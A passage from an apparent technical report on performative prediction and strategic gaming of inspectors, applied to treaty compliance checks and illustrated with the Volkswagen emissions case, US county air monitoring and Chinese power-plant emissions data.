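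- Without smoothness, keep the same response and let the loss be C × max(−1, Yθ) + (γ/2)(θ − 1)², where C is very large. This loss is strongly convex, but it has a kink where Yθ = −1. If ε is 0.1, retraining alternates between 2 and −5.
- With too much sensitivity, let the loss be (Y − θ)² and let deploying θ produce Y = 1 + εθ. Starting from 0, an ε of 0.5 leads to 1, 1.5, 1.75 and eventually 2. At ε = 1 the sequence is 1, 2, 3 and so on, and no stable model exists. At ε = 2 there is a stable model at −1, but retraining runs away from it, through 1, 3, 7 and 15.

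If the response jumps, no value of ε bounds the sensitivity. In another of their examples, the outcome is 1 whenever the model predicts less than ½ and 0 otherwise. An inspector would face this pattern if every firm violated after a low forecast, expecting few audits, and no firm violated after a high one. Its forecasts would alternate between 0 and 1, and all of them would be wrong.

The worked example satisfies the sensitivity condition with ε = ⅓. When the line moves up from 50, the sixth of parties showing a score of 50 move with it. For each point the line rises, violators making up a sixtieth of all parties find it too far to reach and drop back 10 points. Together, these changes shift scores by an average of a third of a point per point of the line, and the shift is no larger at any other line.

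The theorem doesn't apply to a hard pass-or-fail line because the loss stays flat as the line moves until a verdict flips, then jumps. The flat parts break strong convexity, and the jumps break smoothness. This is why the example has several stable lines and why the tie rule can make it cycle. An inspector that fits a smooth score can meet the conditions, and it can make a smooth convex loss strongly convex by adding a penalty on large weights. If it then converts the score into a pass or a fail, the parties respond to the cutoff, and their behavior jumps instead of the loss.

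### The distance between stable and optimal models

Perdomo and colleagues also prove that a stable model can't be far from an optimal one when the loss is strongly convex:

‖θ_PO − θ_PS‖ ≤ 2Lε/γ,

where L is the most that the loss can change when a data point moves by one unit. In the coin example with μ and ε at 0.2, L is 2 and γ is 2, so the two models are at most 0.4 apart. The actual gap is 0.08.

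The bound is less reassuring when L is large. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) show in *Outside the Echo Chamber* that retraining can converge to the worst model available. In their example, deploying θ produces the data point z = εθ and the loss is −βθz + (γ/2)θ², so the performative risk is (γ/2 − εβ)θ².

Let β and γ be 1, let ε be 0.75 and let θ range from −10 to 10. The theorem's conditions hold, and each round of retraining multiplies θ by 0.75, so the model converges to 0. But the performative risk is −0.25θ², which is highest at 0 and falls to −25 at either end of the range. The bound allows the stable and optimal models to be up to 15 apart, and no model in the range is more than 10 away from 0, so the bound doesn't rule out any of them.

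This happens whenever ε is between γ/(2β) and γ/β. The parties' responses in that range are weak enough for retraining to converge, but strong enough that the best model exploits them. An inspector watching its model converge would see no sign of a problem.

### The credit-scoring simulation

Perdomo and colleagues tested retraining on 18,357 records from a public credit dataset, in which 45% of borrowers had defaulted. In their test, a bank trained a logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of features into a probability of default. Applicants could change three of their ten features, namely the share of available credit they used and their numbers of open credit lines and real estate loans. After each deployment, every applicant shifted each of these features by ε times the model's weight on it, in the direction that lowered the predicted risk.

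A larger ε makes it easier for applicants to change their features. When ε is 0.01, moving a feature by one standard deviation is worthwhile only if it improves the applicant's score by more than 50 points. When ε is 80, an improvement of a hundredth of a point is enough.

With the penalty that the researchers added, γ was about 0.054 and β at least 2, so the theorem guaranteed convergence only for ε below about 0.027, and 0.01 was the only value they tried that met this condition. Retraining converged within a few rounds when ε was small and failed to converge when it was large. They also tried a slower method, in which the bank takes one small step towards a better model each round. This converged for small ε too, although none of the values they tried met the method's stricter condition. Retraining may therefore still converge for an inspector whose model falls outside these conditions.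 In a version with two features, retraining ended close to the performatively optimal model when ε was small and oscillated when it was large.

The simulation used data on real borrowers, but a formula determined their responses, and it assumed the smooth costs that the theory requires. The simulation therefore tests how tight the theorem is, but it can't show how large ε would be for firms that rewrite their logs. An inspector would need to know that before relying on the result.

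### Minimising the risk directly

Miller and colleagues look for the optimal model instead of the stable one. This is hard because the inspector sees data only from models it has deployed. Trying nearby models and moving towards the better ones works if the performative risk is convex, since it then has no misleading local minimum. They prove that it is convex when ε is at most γ/(2β), half of the cutoff for retraining, provided the data also meet a condition called mixture dominance. Mixture dominance means that the loss on data from a blend of two models is never higher than the same blend of the losses on each model's data.

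For some kinds of response, the risk can be convex no matter how strongly the parties react. One example is a model that predicts the margin in an election. A forecast of a large margin keeps voters at home, and the effect on the margin is proportional to the model's parameters.

Their main method has two stages. The inspector first deploys randomly chosen models, records the data from each and estimates how the data shift when the parameters change. It also deploys a model with all its parameters at zero, to collect data free of any response. In the second stage, it uses the estimate and the response-free data to simulate the data that any other model would produce, and picks the model with the lowest simulated risk. When the data shift in proportion to the parameters, the number of records needed to get within Δ of the lowest possible risk grows with d/Δ, where d is the number of parameters.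 Searching by trying nearby models instead takes roughly d²/Δ² records. For ten parameters and a Δ of 0.01, these expressions come to 1,000 and 1,000,000.

In the credit simulation with an ε of 0.0001, both the two-stage method and the search through nearby models were clearly more accurate than retraining. The two-stage method needed a few thousand records, while the search hadn't fully converged after a million. With an ε of 100, the two-stage method lost only a little accuracy, retraining stopped improving after about 10,000 records, and the search never reached a useful accuracy. The simulation favored the two-stage method because the applicants responded in exactly the proportional way that the method assumes.

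The inspector in the worked example wouldn't need to deploy random lines. With the line at 50, no party shows a score between 40 and 50, though many show scores on either side. The inspector can infer from this gap that a party will climb up to 10 points, and can set the line at 60 immediately. The same gap appears below every later line, but an inspector that only refits never uses it. If parties had different costs, the gap would be blurred, and the inspector would have to estimate how many parties can climb each distance.

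### Parties that respond slowly

In the original framework, the data depend only on the model now in use. In practice, parties need time to learn a new rule, so their current records also depend on earlier rules. *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, a survey by Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), describes how Gavin Brown, Shlomi Hod and Iden Kalemaj model this. They replace the distribution map with a transition map, which takes the deployed model and the previous round's data and returns the new data. A model and a distribution form a stable pair if the parties have stopped adapting to the model and the model is the best one for that distribution. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner report that Brown and colleagues prove retraining converges to such pairs under a broader version of the sensitivity condition.

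One simple transition map assumes that some share of parties responds to the latest model in each round, while the rest keep their old records. Suppose half of the parties in the worked example respond each time and the line stays at 50. A sixth of violators pass in the first round, a quarter in the second, and eventually a third. An inspector that tests its line after one round sees only half of the errors it will eventually make. If it refits after every round, as before, the line reaches 56 one round later than when everybody responded at once.

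Brown and colleagues also define a best long-run model, the one with the lowest loss on the data that result from using it indefinitely. Kehrenberg and colleagues point out that this model may do badly until the parties have adapted, and that Brown and colleagues propose intermediate models for that period. In the worked example, a line at 60 refuses a quarter of the compliant parties if it is applied before they have adapted, so an inspector would do better to announce the line and give everyone time to reach it before applying it.

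### Neural networks

The convergence theorem measures the distance between models by their parameters, which makes little sense for a neural network. Swapping two units in a network changes its weights but not its verdicts, so the parties have no reason to respond differently. The theorem also requires the loss to be convex in the parameters, and a neural network's loss isn't.

Kehrenberg and colleagues describe work by Mofakhami and colleagues, who assume that the data depend only on what a model predicts for each input, so two networks with the same outputs lead to the same data even if their weights differ. This makes strong convexity easier to satisfy, because squared error is strongly convex in the prediction even when it isn't in the weights. The assumption also suits inspection, because a state that has examined the network may know every weight but still cares only about which records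 pass.

Mofakhami and colleagues also use a different model of gaming, in which a refused loan applicant replaces some features with those of other, randomly chosen people instead of calculating the best change to make. This keeps the changed records realistic, which is hard to ensure when applicants can move their features anywhere. Suppose that refused parties in the worked example each copy the honest score of a randomly chosen party. With the line at 50, half of all parties score 50 or more, so half of the violators pass, compared with a third when they climb.

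Retraining now leaves the line at 50, because at each score above 50 there are two compliant parties for every violator. This line is also optimal, because raising it would refuse more compliant parties than violators. The best line and the effect of retraining therefore both depend on how parties cheat, which the inspector has to find out for itself.

### Missing evidence

According to Kehrenberg and colleagues, nobody appears to have published a distribution map measured in the real world. To measure one, researchers would have to deploy many models and record how people responded to each, which is expensive, slow and sometimes unethical. The map would cover only the models they tried. Almost all experiments in the field therefore add a simulated response to a real or artificial dataset. Methods that retrain many times look practical in these experiments because simulating a response is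 quick, but a bank might have to wait years between rounds.

An inspector could instead fit a simple model of the response and accept that it will be somewhat wrong. Kehrenberg and colleagues describe two ways of handling the error. Lin and Zrnic prove limits on how much a wrong model can worsen the result, and argue that using one is usually still worthwhile. Xue and Sun choose the predictive model that does best in the worst case across responses close to the inspector's best guess, much as Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld do for uncertain costs.

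Gaming is only one way an inspector can affect its own data. *When Predictions Shape Reality*, Fybish and Susnjak's (2025) review of 84 works, lists strategic classification as one of several kinds of feedback loop. In another, earlier decisions determine which outcomes a model's operator sees. A lender learns only whether the people it lent to repaid, and an inspector that audits only suspicious firms learns nothing about violators that look clean. In a third, groups that a model scores poorly stop appearing in its data. If states left an agreement after being falsely accused, for example, an inspector that retrained afterwards would have fewer examples of compliant parties with poor records.

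### Stability and compliance

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner note that stability is easy to check. The inspector collects data under the current model, refits, and sees whether any other model does better. Treaty members could run this test themselves if they had the records and each party's true status. If the current model passed, they would know that no other model does better on the current records, but not how a different model would do after the parties had responded to it. They would need to know that for every model to establish that one is optimal.

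The test also depends on where the labels come from. In the worked example, the inspector learned the truth about every party. If it learned the truth about only three quarters of the violators that passed and counted the rest as compliant, the line would stop at 54. A fifth of violators pass there, and the inspector would measure an error of 7.5% when the true figure is 10%. If it discovered only half of the violators that passed, the line would stay at 50. An inspector that treated its own verdicts as the truth would measure no errors, and its model would be stable from the start.

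A model can be stable and make no errors while every party violates the rules. Suppose that complying is burdensome, that parties do it only to get a pass, and that the inspector refuses everybody. Then everyone violates and every refusal is correct. This inspector is stable and optimal, because performative risk counts wrong verdicts, not violations.

Miller and colleagues suggest adding a penalty to the loss for undesirable data, such as a high rate of default. An inspector could penalise violations in the same way, but the penalty wouldn't change which model retraining selects. Retraining compares models on one fixed set of records, where the number of violations is the same for every model. The penalty has an effect only if the inspector predicts how each rule would change the parties' conduct, or tries different rules and counts the violations.

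Random audits are a better measure for treaty members than stability, because they estimate how many violators are passing, whatever the model has learned. If that number is high, members can try a stricter line. In the worked example, one round at 60 is enough, because the inspector then makes no mistakes and refitting doesn't move the line.

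## Adjusting for a few powerful and patient parties

A treaty on AI research might have three members. Its inspector would get three sets of records a year, from states that will report again the next year, know each other and helped write the rules. Most of the theorems so far assume many small parties, each judged once and acting alone.

### When each party is its own population

In the worked example, an inspector who sets the line at 55 misjudges 8.3% of all parties. An agency that judges 1,000 firms this way gets about 83 wrong every year. A treaty body that judges three states this way has a 77% chance of getting all three right. But if one of them is a violator with an honest score of 47, the body misjudges that state every year, and the low average error does not protect the other two.

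The body can't learn its error rate from experience either. An inspector that was wrong 63% of the time would still get three verdicts in a row correct 5% of the time. Even 30 correct verdicts are consistent with an error rate of almost 10%. Ten years of records from one state also don't count as ten independent cases.

Learning the line from a small sample also works poorly. Hardt and colleagues' algorithm puts the line 10 points above the lowest compliant score in the sample. With 1,750 compliant parties, that lowest score will be very close to 50. With only two, it averages about 63, and the resulting line excludes a third of all compliant parties on average.

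A guarantee that holds for each party separately still works when there are only a few parties. Suppose the true standard is 50, passing is worth 10 to a state, and each point it adds to its score costs it 1. A pass mark of 60 then gives the correct verdict on that state whatever its honest score. But if one of three states can rewrite its logs at a cost of 0.5 a point, it can pass with an honest score just above 40, and knowing the other two states' costs doesn't help the inspector detect this. The inspector should therefore put its effort into measuring each state's costs instead of collecting more verdicts.

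### A small number of inspectors

The number of inspectors matters too. *Population size effects on strategic classification dynamics* (Couto, Barsotti and Santos, 2026) models institutions, such as banks, that judge a larger population of users. Each institution sets a medium or a high threshold. Good users can leave their records alone or make an effort to raise them, and bad users can fake or improve. Players tend to copy others of their kind who are doing better, rather than calculate a best response, and very rarely one tries something at random.

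Couto and colleagues first looked at 100 institutions and 200 users, half of them good, where medium-threshold institutions could recognise fakes. The system settled into a state that suited everyone, in which institutions used medium thresholds, good users made no extra effort and bad users improved. With 10 institutions and 290 users, it spent about 14% of the time in a harsher state, in which all institutions were strict, good users made an effort to reach the high threshold and bad users faked without success. The verdicts were about as accurate as before, but good users had to make more effort.

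The harsher state appears because a small group can adopt a bad rule by luck. In the better state, a strict institution earns less than the others. By the formula Couto and colleagues use, the chance that one strict newcomer still converts all the rest is about 3 in 100 trillion among 100 institutions and 1.8% among 10, and would be 24% among three. But fewer institutions also try fewer random changes, so the harsher state doesn't always become more common as their number falls. When fakes could fool medium-threshold institutions and 80% of users were good, it was most common with about 30 institutions.

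The study always has at least 200 users, so it doesn't test what happens with three inspected states. It is more relevant to treaties whose members inspect each other, as most two-party arms control agreements require. One member's inspectors could become stricter for no good reason, and the others could copy them. But states, unlike the institutions in the model, can meet and agree on a common standard.

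### Parties that accept a loss now

A party that expects to be judged again may act against its immediate interest to mislead the inspector. Take a violating state with an honest score of 45. The inspector sets the line at 50 for a trial year. If the state climbs, the inspector will raise the line to 60 permanently; otherwise the line will stay at 50. Climbing in the trial year earns the state 5 that year and nothing afterwards. Holding back earns it nothing in the trial year and 5 in every later year, a total of 45 over ten years. A state that thinks ahead will hold back, and the inspector will conclude that a line at 50 is safe.

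Haghtalab, Lykouris and colleagues (2022), in *Learning in Stackelberg Games with Non-myopic Agents*, study inspectors that learn from parties like this. They assume that a party knows the inspector's learning method and values a gain in the next round at γ times the same gain now, where γ is less than 1. They make the inspector wait before it uses what it has seen. If the delay is long enough, it is no longer worthwhile for a party to give up something today for a benefit that arrives only after the delay.

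In the trial-year case, suppose the inspector acts on the first year's records only after D years. Holding back is then worthwhile only if γ^D/(1 − γ) is more than 1. A state with γ at 0.5 stops holding back once the delay reaches two years, but a state with γ at 0.9 stops only at 22 years, and the inspector has to let a known violator pass every year during the delay. Weekly inspection requires an even longer delay, because a state gives up very little by holding back for one week. For the state with γ at 0.9, the delay would have to be about 59 years, unless the inspector judged a whole year's records together.

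Haghtalab and colleagues prove the general version. Write T_γ for 1/(1 − γ), which is roughly the number of rounds the party cares about. If the inspector delays its use of every record by

D = T_γ × ln(T_γ/ε)

rounds, rounded up, the party never gives up more than ε in any round, on a scale where payoffs run from 0 to 1. With γ at 0.9 and ε at 0.1, the delay is 47 rounds. The inspector then needs a rule that tolerates small departures from the best response. In the worked example, an ε of 0.1 is worth 1 point, so a line at 61 stops every violator. At worst, it also refuses the 5% of compliant parties that score below 52 and gain too little from climbing to bother.

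With this delay, a version of the trial-and-error method of Dong and colleagues works against patient parties. Apart from logarithmic factors, its regret over T rounds with d features grows no faster than

T_γ^(1/4) × √d × T^(3/4).

Patience therefore adds only the factor T_γ^(1/4). With γ at 0.9, the inspector needs about ten times as many rounds to reach the same average regret, and the method was already too slow for annual inspections without this factor. The inspector also has to know γ. A government that expects to lose the next election may care much less about the following decade than one that expects to stay in power, and neither will disclose its discount factor.

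The results are better when the inspector has less to learn. If it only has to divide its guards or visits among n sites, and one attacker picks a site each round, regret grows roughly like n × (log T + T_γ), so patience adds a fixed amount to the total instead of multiplying it. Haghtalab and colleagues also consider a seller trying to learn a returning buyer's secret valuation, which resembles an inspector trying to learn how far one state will climb. The seller tries a price in the middle of the remaining range, but rules out only a quarter of the range after each answer in case the answer is misleading. It then charges a safe price until it asks again. With γ = 0.9, the first wait is 37 rounds.

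They suggest that a third party could enforce the delay by withholding information from the learner. A treaty secretariat could do this by sealing each year's findings until an agreed date. An inspector that estimates costs by timing its own engineers doesn't need the delay, because the state has no chance to mislead it.

### The slower side leads

*Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* (Zrnic, Mazumdar et al., 2021) shows that the side that adapts more slowly becomes the leader of the Stackelberg game. If a spam filter stays the same for months, spammers adapt to it, so the filter's designer has in effect moved first. If the filter retrains every few hours, spammers who change their emails once a week do best to choose emails that will still get through after the filter has reacted. Ride-hailing drivers have used this order of play by logging off together, waiting for the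 pricing algorithm to raise fares in response to the shortage, and then logging back on.

A firm that can rewrite its logs in an afternoon adapts faster than an inspector that needs treaty members to approve every update. The inspector therefore leads, and when it leads, its best line is at 60. Zrnic and colleagues prove that a slow inspector can find its best rule by trial and error, and that under some conditions the firm doesn't even need to finish adapting between updates. But a slow inspector loses this advantage if it only refits its line to last year's records. In the worked example, its line then settles at 56.

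When states file once a year and the inspector retrains every night, the states in effect move first. Zrnic and colleagues give cases where both sides do better this way than when the inspector moves first. In one, an inspector predicts an outcome from a single feature whose true weight is 1, and each party can add up to 2 to its feature. If the inspector moves first, it expects everyone to add 2 and cuts the weight to 0.2, so each party gains 0.4. If the parties move first, they know that the inspector will cut the weight further the more they add. Their best choice is to add 1, which brings the weight down to 0.5 and gains them 0.5. The inspector's avoidable error also falls, from 0.4 to 0.25. The example relies on a formula without a constant term, because a constant could subtract whatever everybody added.

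In the worked example, the inspector does worse by moving second. If the violators move first as a group, those scoring above 42.5 can spread themselves over the scores from 50 to 60, slightly more thinly than the compliant parties there. An inspector that refits immediately finds more compliant parties than violators at each of these scores, so it leaves the line at 50. Almost a quarter of violators then pass, whereas none would pass a fixed line at 60. The violators have to stick to the plan, though each would rather stop at 50 than spend up to 10 reaching a higher score.

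In Zrnic and colleagues' model, only the inspector chooses how fast it adapts, but a state can also choose its own pace. It could refuse to file more than once a year so that a fast inspector has to react to it. Treaty members can prevent this by fixing the rule for a set period and requiring states to file their records within that period.

### When one party's gaming affects another

In the standard game, each party responds to the inspector as if the others didn't exist. *Strategic Classification with Externalities* (Hossain, Micha and colleagues, 2024) reduces each party's payoff by an amount that depends on what the other parties do. If many applicants to a university claim to be top of their class, for example, the university may become suspicious and check all of them.

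In one of their formulas, the extra cost to a party grows with the square of its own manipulation times the square of the others'. Suppose two states each gain 2 for every unit they add to a score, and the cost of adding m units is m². A state on its own would add 1 unit. If the shared risk adds a further cost to each of 0.9 × m² × (the other's m)², each adds about 0.70. If they could agree on how much to add, each would add only about 0.60 and both would be slightly better off, because each would take account of the suspicion it brings on the other.

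Hossain and colleagues prove that the parties' choices settle into a single Nash equilibrium if the cost is squared distance, the extra cost is convex, and any two parties harm each other equally. The inspector can then calculate the equilibrium and train a classifier against it. The equal-harm condition probably does not hold for a treaty, since a large state's faked logs would cast doubt on everyone's, while a small state's might not. The sample size in their learning guarantee is also the number of groups of parties, not the number of individual parties, and a treaty has only one group, whereas a university sees a new group of applicants every year.

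Pass-or-fail verdicts don't fit the smooth model. In a small example, three violating states each have an honest score of 45 and need 50 to pass. A state loses 5 by faking, gains 10 by passing and loses 30 if the inspector catches it. The inspector becomes more alert as it sees more suspicious records, so each faker's chance of being caught is 10% if one state fakes, 20% if two do and 30% if all three do.

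| States that fake | Chance of detection for each | Expected gain for each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 2 |
| 2 | 20% | −1 |
| 3 | 30% | −4 |

Exactly one state should fake, but nothing in the game determines which one. If the states can't talk to each other and all reason alike, each fakes with probability one third. They gain nothing on average, and the inspector catches someone about once in six years. If they take turns, one state fakes every year and each earns 2 every third year. The inspector then catches someone only once in ten years. The average number of fakes is the same in both cases, so the inspector can't tell from that number whether the states are cooperating. The inspector can end both patterns by raising the chance of catching a lone faker to just over one sixth.

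### Changing what the inspector learns

Parties can also cooperate to influence the inspector's training. Research on this, called algorithmic collective action, mostly studies users of digital platforms. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner mention strategies for getting underrepresented artists more exposure on music streaming services and for raising ride-hailing prices. In the basic model, a group that supplies a share α of the data agrees on how to edit its records, and the firm trains on a mix of edited and unedited data.

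In a treaty, α can be very large. Suppose three states have 100 facilities each, half of them compliant, and two of the states agree to use an unusual file layout for all their compliant facilities and no others. In the third state, 10% of compliant facilities and 10% of violating ones happen to use the same layout. The inspector then sees 110 records with this layout, of which 105 are from compliant facilities, and learns that the layout is a sign of compliance. The next year, the two states use it for their violating facilities as well.

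Two firms among 1,000 would achieve nothing with the same trick. If each firm has 100 facilities and the other 998 firms use the layout as the third state does, the two firms' 100 records with that layout are mixed with almost 10,000 others, and only 50.5% of the total come from compliant facilities.

A group acting together can still have a significant influence on training that resists any single party, as *Statistical Collusion by Collectives on Learning Platforms* (2025) points out. The paper adds that members want some assurance of success before they alter their data, since doing so may be risky for them. *Crowding Out The Noise* (2025) lists free-riding among the classic obstacles to collective action. Uncertainty about success and free-riding are both smaller obstacles for two allied states, which can test the plan on their own copy of the inspector and can each see whether the other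 does its part.

A treaty may also contain rival blocs that try to influence the inspector in different ways. *Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (2025) models several groups, each with its own size and editing rule, whose edited records all enter one training set. Battiloro, Greiner and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives*, derive bounds on a group's influence that the group can compute with only partial knowledge of the others' sizes and plans. They checked the bounds on classifiers trained on edited synthetic and US Census data. A bloc could use such a bound to decide whether a plan is worth the risk. The inspector has a simpler defence, which is to train a separate model on each state's records and ignore any feature, such as a file layout, that predicts compliance in some states but not in others.

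### How much the inspector can demand

*Performative Power* (Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner, 2022) measures influence in the other direction, defining a firm's performative power as the largest average change in people's data that it can cause by changing its model. In the worked example, with the line at 50 and distance measured in points, moving the line changes parties' scores by at most 1.7 points on average, because a single line affects only the parties near it. If the inspector could set a separate line for each party, the figure would be almost 10. An inspector that negotiates separate terms with each of three states is close to the second case, so it can ask much more of each state than an agency with one rule for everybody.

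The power depends on how much better a pass is than the party's best alternative. If Δγ is that difference and L is the most that a record can move per unit of cost, then

performative power ≤ 2LΔγ.

The factor of 2 appears because a party's record may already be up to LΔγ from the honest one in one direction, and a new rule may move it to the same distance on the other side.

Suppose every state can leave the treaty, and leaving is worth 4 to it. Passing is then worth only 6 more than leaving, so no state will climb more than 6 points. The best line falls from 60 to 56. The inspector still judges everyone correctly, and the average burden on compliant states falls from 1.25 to 0.45. If only compliant states have this option, perhaps because they have allies to rely on, violators will still climb up to 10 points. The best line then stays at 60, and the tenth of compliant states that score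 below 54 leave.

Competition between inspectors removes their power. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner prove this for two firms that offer the same service to people who choose whichever treats them better. Each firm gains from accepting a qualified person and loses as much from accepting an unqualified one, and each undercuts the other's threshold until neither can go lower without making a loss. In the worked example, two rival certifiers with these incentives would lower their thresholds to 30, where every violator passes. If the two worked together, they would have the power of a single inspector. Treaty members should therefore not let states choose who certifies them.

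### Members that write the rule and can leave

Unlike a loan applicant, a treaty member can vote on the threshold it will be judged by, and its honest score affects its vote. Suppose three states are choosing between thresholds of 50 and 60. One is a violator with an honest score of 45, and the other two comply and have honest scores of 52 and 75. The violator prefers the lower threshold because it would gain 5. The state at 52 would save 8, so it also prefers the lower threshold unless an undetected violation would harm it by more than that. If both vote for the lower threshold, it wins two to one. The violator can avoid revealing its reasons by arguing, truthfully, that a threshold of 60 is hard on honest states with untidy records.

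If the treaty requires unanimity, the violator can block any rule that would catch it. It can also influence the figures used to set the rule. If it persuades the others that a point costs 2 when it really costs 1, they will set the line at 55, and every violator above 45 will pass. Members could reduce this problem by agreeing on how to measure costs and calculate the line before any of them knows how it will score, although a state that already plans to cheat would still argue for a weak method.

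Leaving also matters more in a treaty, because one departure changes what the agreement is worth to everyone else. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that states would prefer mutual restraint to a race for superintelligence and will race only if they believe that others will. Suppose that a pass is worth 10 while all three states stay in the treaty and 3 once any of them leaves, and that leaving is worth 4. With the line at 60, the compliant state at 52 needs 8 to reach it, so passing would net 2 and the state does better to leave. A pass is then worth only 3 to the other two, so they do better to leave as well.

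An inspector of these states therefore has to keep every compliant member's gain above 4, which means setting the line no higher than 56. A violator that has nothing to gain by leaving will still raise its score by up to 10 points, and the inspector needs audits to stop it. A state that can leave may refuse to pay a fine, in which case the chance of detection has to be 40% instead of 13%.

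## Comparing the predicted responses with real ones

The worked example predicts what every party will do because it sets the value of a pass and the cost of each point. An inspector of real firms or states has to find out whether they behave that way. The experiment in Kenya tested this on people by paying them. For firms and governments, researchers have had to look for traces of gaming in data, and have found some among carmakers, American counties and Chinese power plants, all of which knew how regulators measured them.

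### Signs of gaming in the records

Gaming can leave a cluster of scores at or just above the passing line. In the worked example, where the line is 50, a sixth of all parties show exactly 50 and nobody shows a score between 40 and 50. If everyone reported honestly, only about 1.3% would score between 50 and 51, and a sixth would score between 40 and 50. Even if gaming costs differed between parties, there would be more scores just above the line and fewer just below it than under honest reporting.

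An inspector who sees a heap of scores at the line has to audit some of the parties in it to find out what kind they are. With the line at 60, an eighth of all parties show exactly 60, and all of them are compliant. Firms that really improve their conduct, but stop once they pass, would also produce a heap.

Another sign is that a party does better when it knows the inspector is watching. A third is that its reported values differ from measurements that somebody else made. An inspector can look for both signs in a single state, because they come from comparing a party with itself. Three states have too few scores to show a heap, but an inspector might find one among the hundreds of facilities that a large state reports on.

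### Volkswagen's emissions tests

Volkswagen sold about 590,000 diesel vehicles in the United States with software that recognised an official emissions test. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency's page *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, the software turned the emissions controls fully on only during the test. In normal driving, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

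The standard laboratory test couldn't detect this. For *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (2014), Thompson, Carder and colleagues fitted three diesel cars with portable instruments and drove them on five routes in California, including motorways, city streets and a mountain road. One car exceeded the nitrogen oxide limit by a factor of 15 to 35, and another by a factor of 5 to 20. In the laboratory, the first emitted about half the limit and the second a little over a third. WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) identifies both as Volkswagens.

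Thompson and colleagues checked the cars for faults and found none. They also drove with warm engines, which normally emit less than cold ones. But they limited their conclusions to the three cars, and their results didn't prove that anybody had cheated. The third car met the standard on most routes but exceeded it about tenfold on the mountain road. One of the Volkswagens met the standard on flat stretches of highway at a steady speed.

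The evidence of intent came from the legal case. The Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion* announced that the company would plead guilty to three felony counts over a scheme to cheat on the tests. In the plea agreement, Volkswagen accepted the government's statement of facts as true.

The case is less informative about cost. The benefit of passing is clear, because manufacturers couldn't sell a vehicle in the United States without an EPA certificate, according to a Department of Justice court filing. Volkswagen evidently expected cheating to cost it less than meeting the standard in all conditions, but we can't tell from the road tests how much less. The $4.3 billion in penalties comes to about $7,300 per vehicle, and Volkswagen also agreed to separate settlements. These losses don't tell us what it expected to lose when it wrote the software.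 The test that raised the alarm was far cheaper, with a project award of about $69,000, according to CAFEE (2019), the West Virginia University centre that ran it.

In the theory, a party moves just far enough to pass. The two Volkswagens passed the laboratory test by a wide margin, so an inspector looking for results clustered just inside the limit would have missed them. The cars already had the emissions controls, and running them fully during a test presumably cost almost nothing. If a firm can switch its whole operation to a clean mode during an inspection, its cost doesn't depend on how much its score has to improve. Measuring such a firm when it doesn't expect an inspection would help, but raising the passing line wouldn't.

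### Air quality on monitored and unmonitored days

The Clean Air Act sets limits on fine particles in the air, and every American county has to meet them. If a county fails, its factories face tougher permits and its government can lose federal highway money. Many monitoring sites measure particles only once every six days, because staff have to collect and analyse filters. The EPA publishes the year's dates in advance.

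*Unwatched Pollution* (Zou, 2021) used data from a satellite that passes over each site every morning, whether or not the monitor is running. The study covered 1,193 sites in 563 counties from 2001 to 2013. Particle pollution was 1.6% lower on monitored days than on unmonitored days, about the same as the difference between weekends and weekdays. Pollution didn't differ significantly among the unmonitored days.

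Zou made several comparisons to check that the calendar caused this:

- Sites that measured pollution every day showed no such gap.
- More than 800 sites measured other pollutants, mostly on the same six-day calendar, but no standard applied to their results. They showed no gap either.
- At 490 sites that later closed, the gap was about 2.1% while they operated and disappeared afterwards. Pollution rose on the days when the monitor would have been running and barely changed on the others, so polluters had been cutting back on monitored days instead of moving pollution to other days.

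The gap was largest, at more than 7%, when the previous month's particle level was above the annual limit, and it was almost zero when pollution was far below the limit. This fits the theory, because a county far below the limit has no reason to act, like a party in the worked example that already passes.

A gap of this size can change whether a county meets the limit. Suppose the limit is 15 micrograms per cubic metre, and a county's true average is 15.8, with air 7% dirtier on unmonitored days all year. Its monitor would record an average of about 14.9, and the county would pass.

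Satellite readings can't show who decided to cut pollution, or why. Zou found better evidence of a decision in the public warnings that ask people to drive less and save energy when the air is bad. Local governments have some discretion over when to issue them. About 100 of the 6,232 warnings seem to have depended on the monitoring calendar, and a warning was 10% more likely to begin on a monitored day. This suggests that some officials timed warnings to improve the monitors' readings, but it doesn't show which warnings were timed this way.

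The study doesn't measure costs directly either, but one result may indicate which parties have low ones. Counties with many jobs in wood products were more likely to have large gaps. Wood plants use only about 60% of their capacity, so they can shift production from one day to another. Power stations often run around the clock, so shifting production would be expensive for them.

More frequent monitoring seems to help. At sites that measured every third day, the gap was below 0.3% and not statistically significant, although Zou found signs of gaming at some of them. A random calendar would be harder to run because staff need notice to collect the filters, and local officials who receive that notice might pass it on to polluters.

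Local governments can also stop a monitor from running. Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021, *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*) tested whether monitors shut down more often on days for which local governments had forecast bad air. They found that one monitor in Jersey City collected 33% fewer samples on those days and, among more than 1,300 monitors, identified clusters with similar behaviour in 14 metropolitan areas. An inspector should therefore check whether a party's logs tend to go missing when it has most to hide.

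### Chinese power plants and satellite readings

In July 2014 China lowered the sulphur dioxide limit for existing coal power plants from 400 milligrams per cubic metre to 200 in most places and to 50 in "key regions", which were heavily polluted and densely populated. Instruments in the plants' chimneys sent hourly readings to a public website.

Karplus, Zhang and Almond (2018), in *Quantifying coal power plant responses to tighter SO2 emissions standards in China*, compared these readings with satellite measurements. They had data from 256 plants in four provinces. The satellite can't separate one plant from its neighbours, so for the comparison they used 35 plants that each had at least half of the coal power capacity within 35 km. They report changes in log points, which come to roughly these percentages:

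| Region | New limit | Change in reported concentration | Change in satellite reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other regions | 200 | −28% | −19% |
| Key regions | 50 | −40% | about 0% |

The satellite measures all sulphur dioxide in the area, so it should record a smaller fall than the chimney monitors do. In the regions with the milder limit, the two falls almost matched once the researchers kept only plants with at least 70% of the local capacity. In the key regions, the plants reported a larger cut, but the satellite detected none. The researchers found no similar fall when they repeated the analysis with a false deadline in July 2015.

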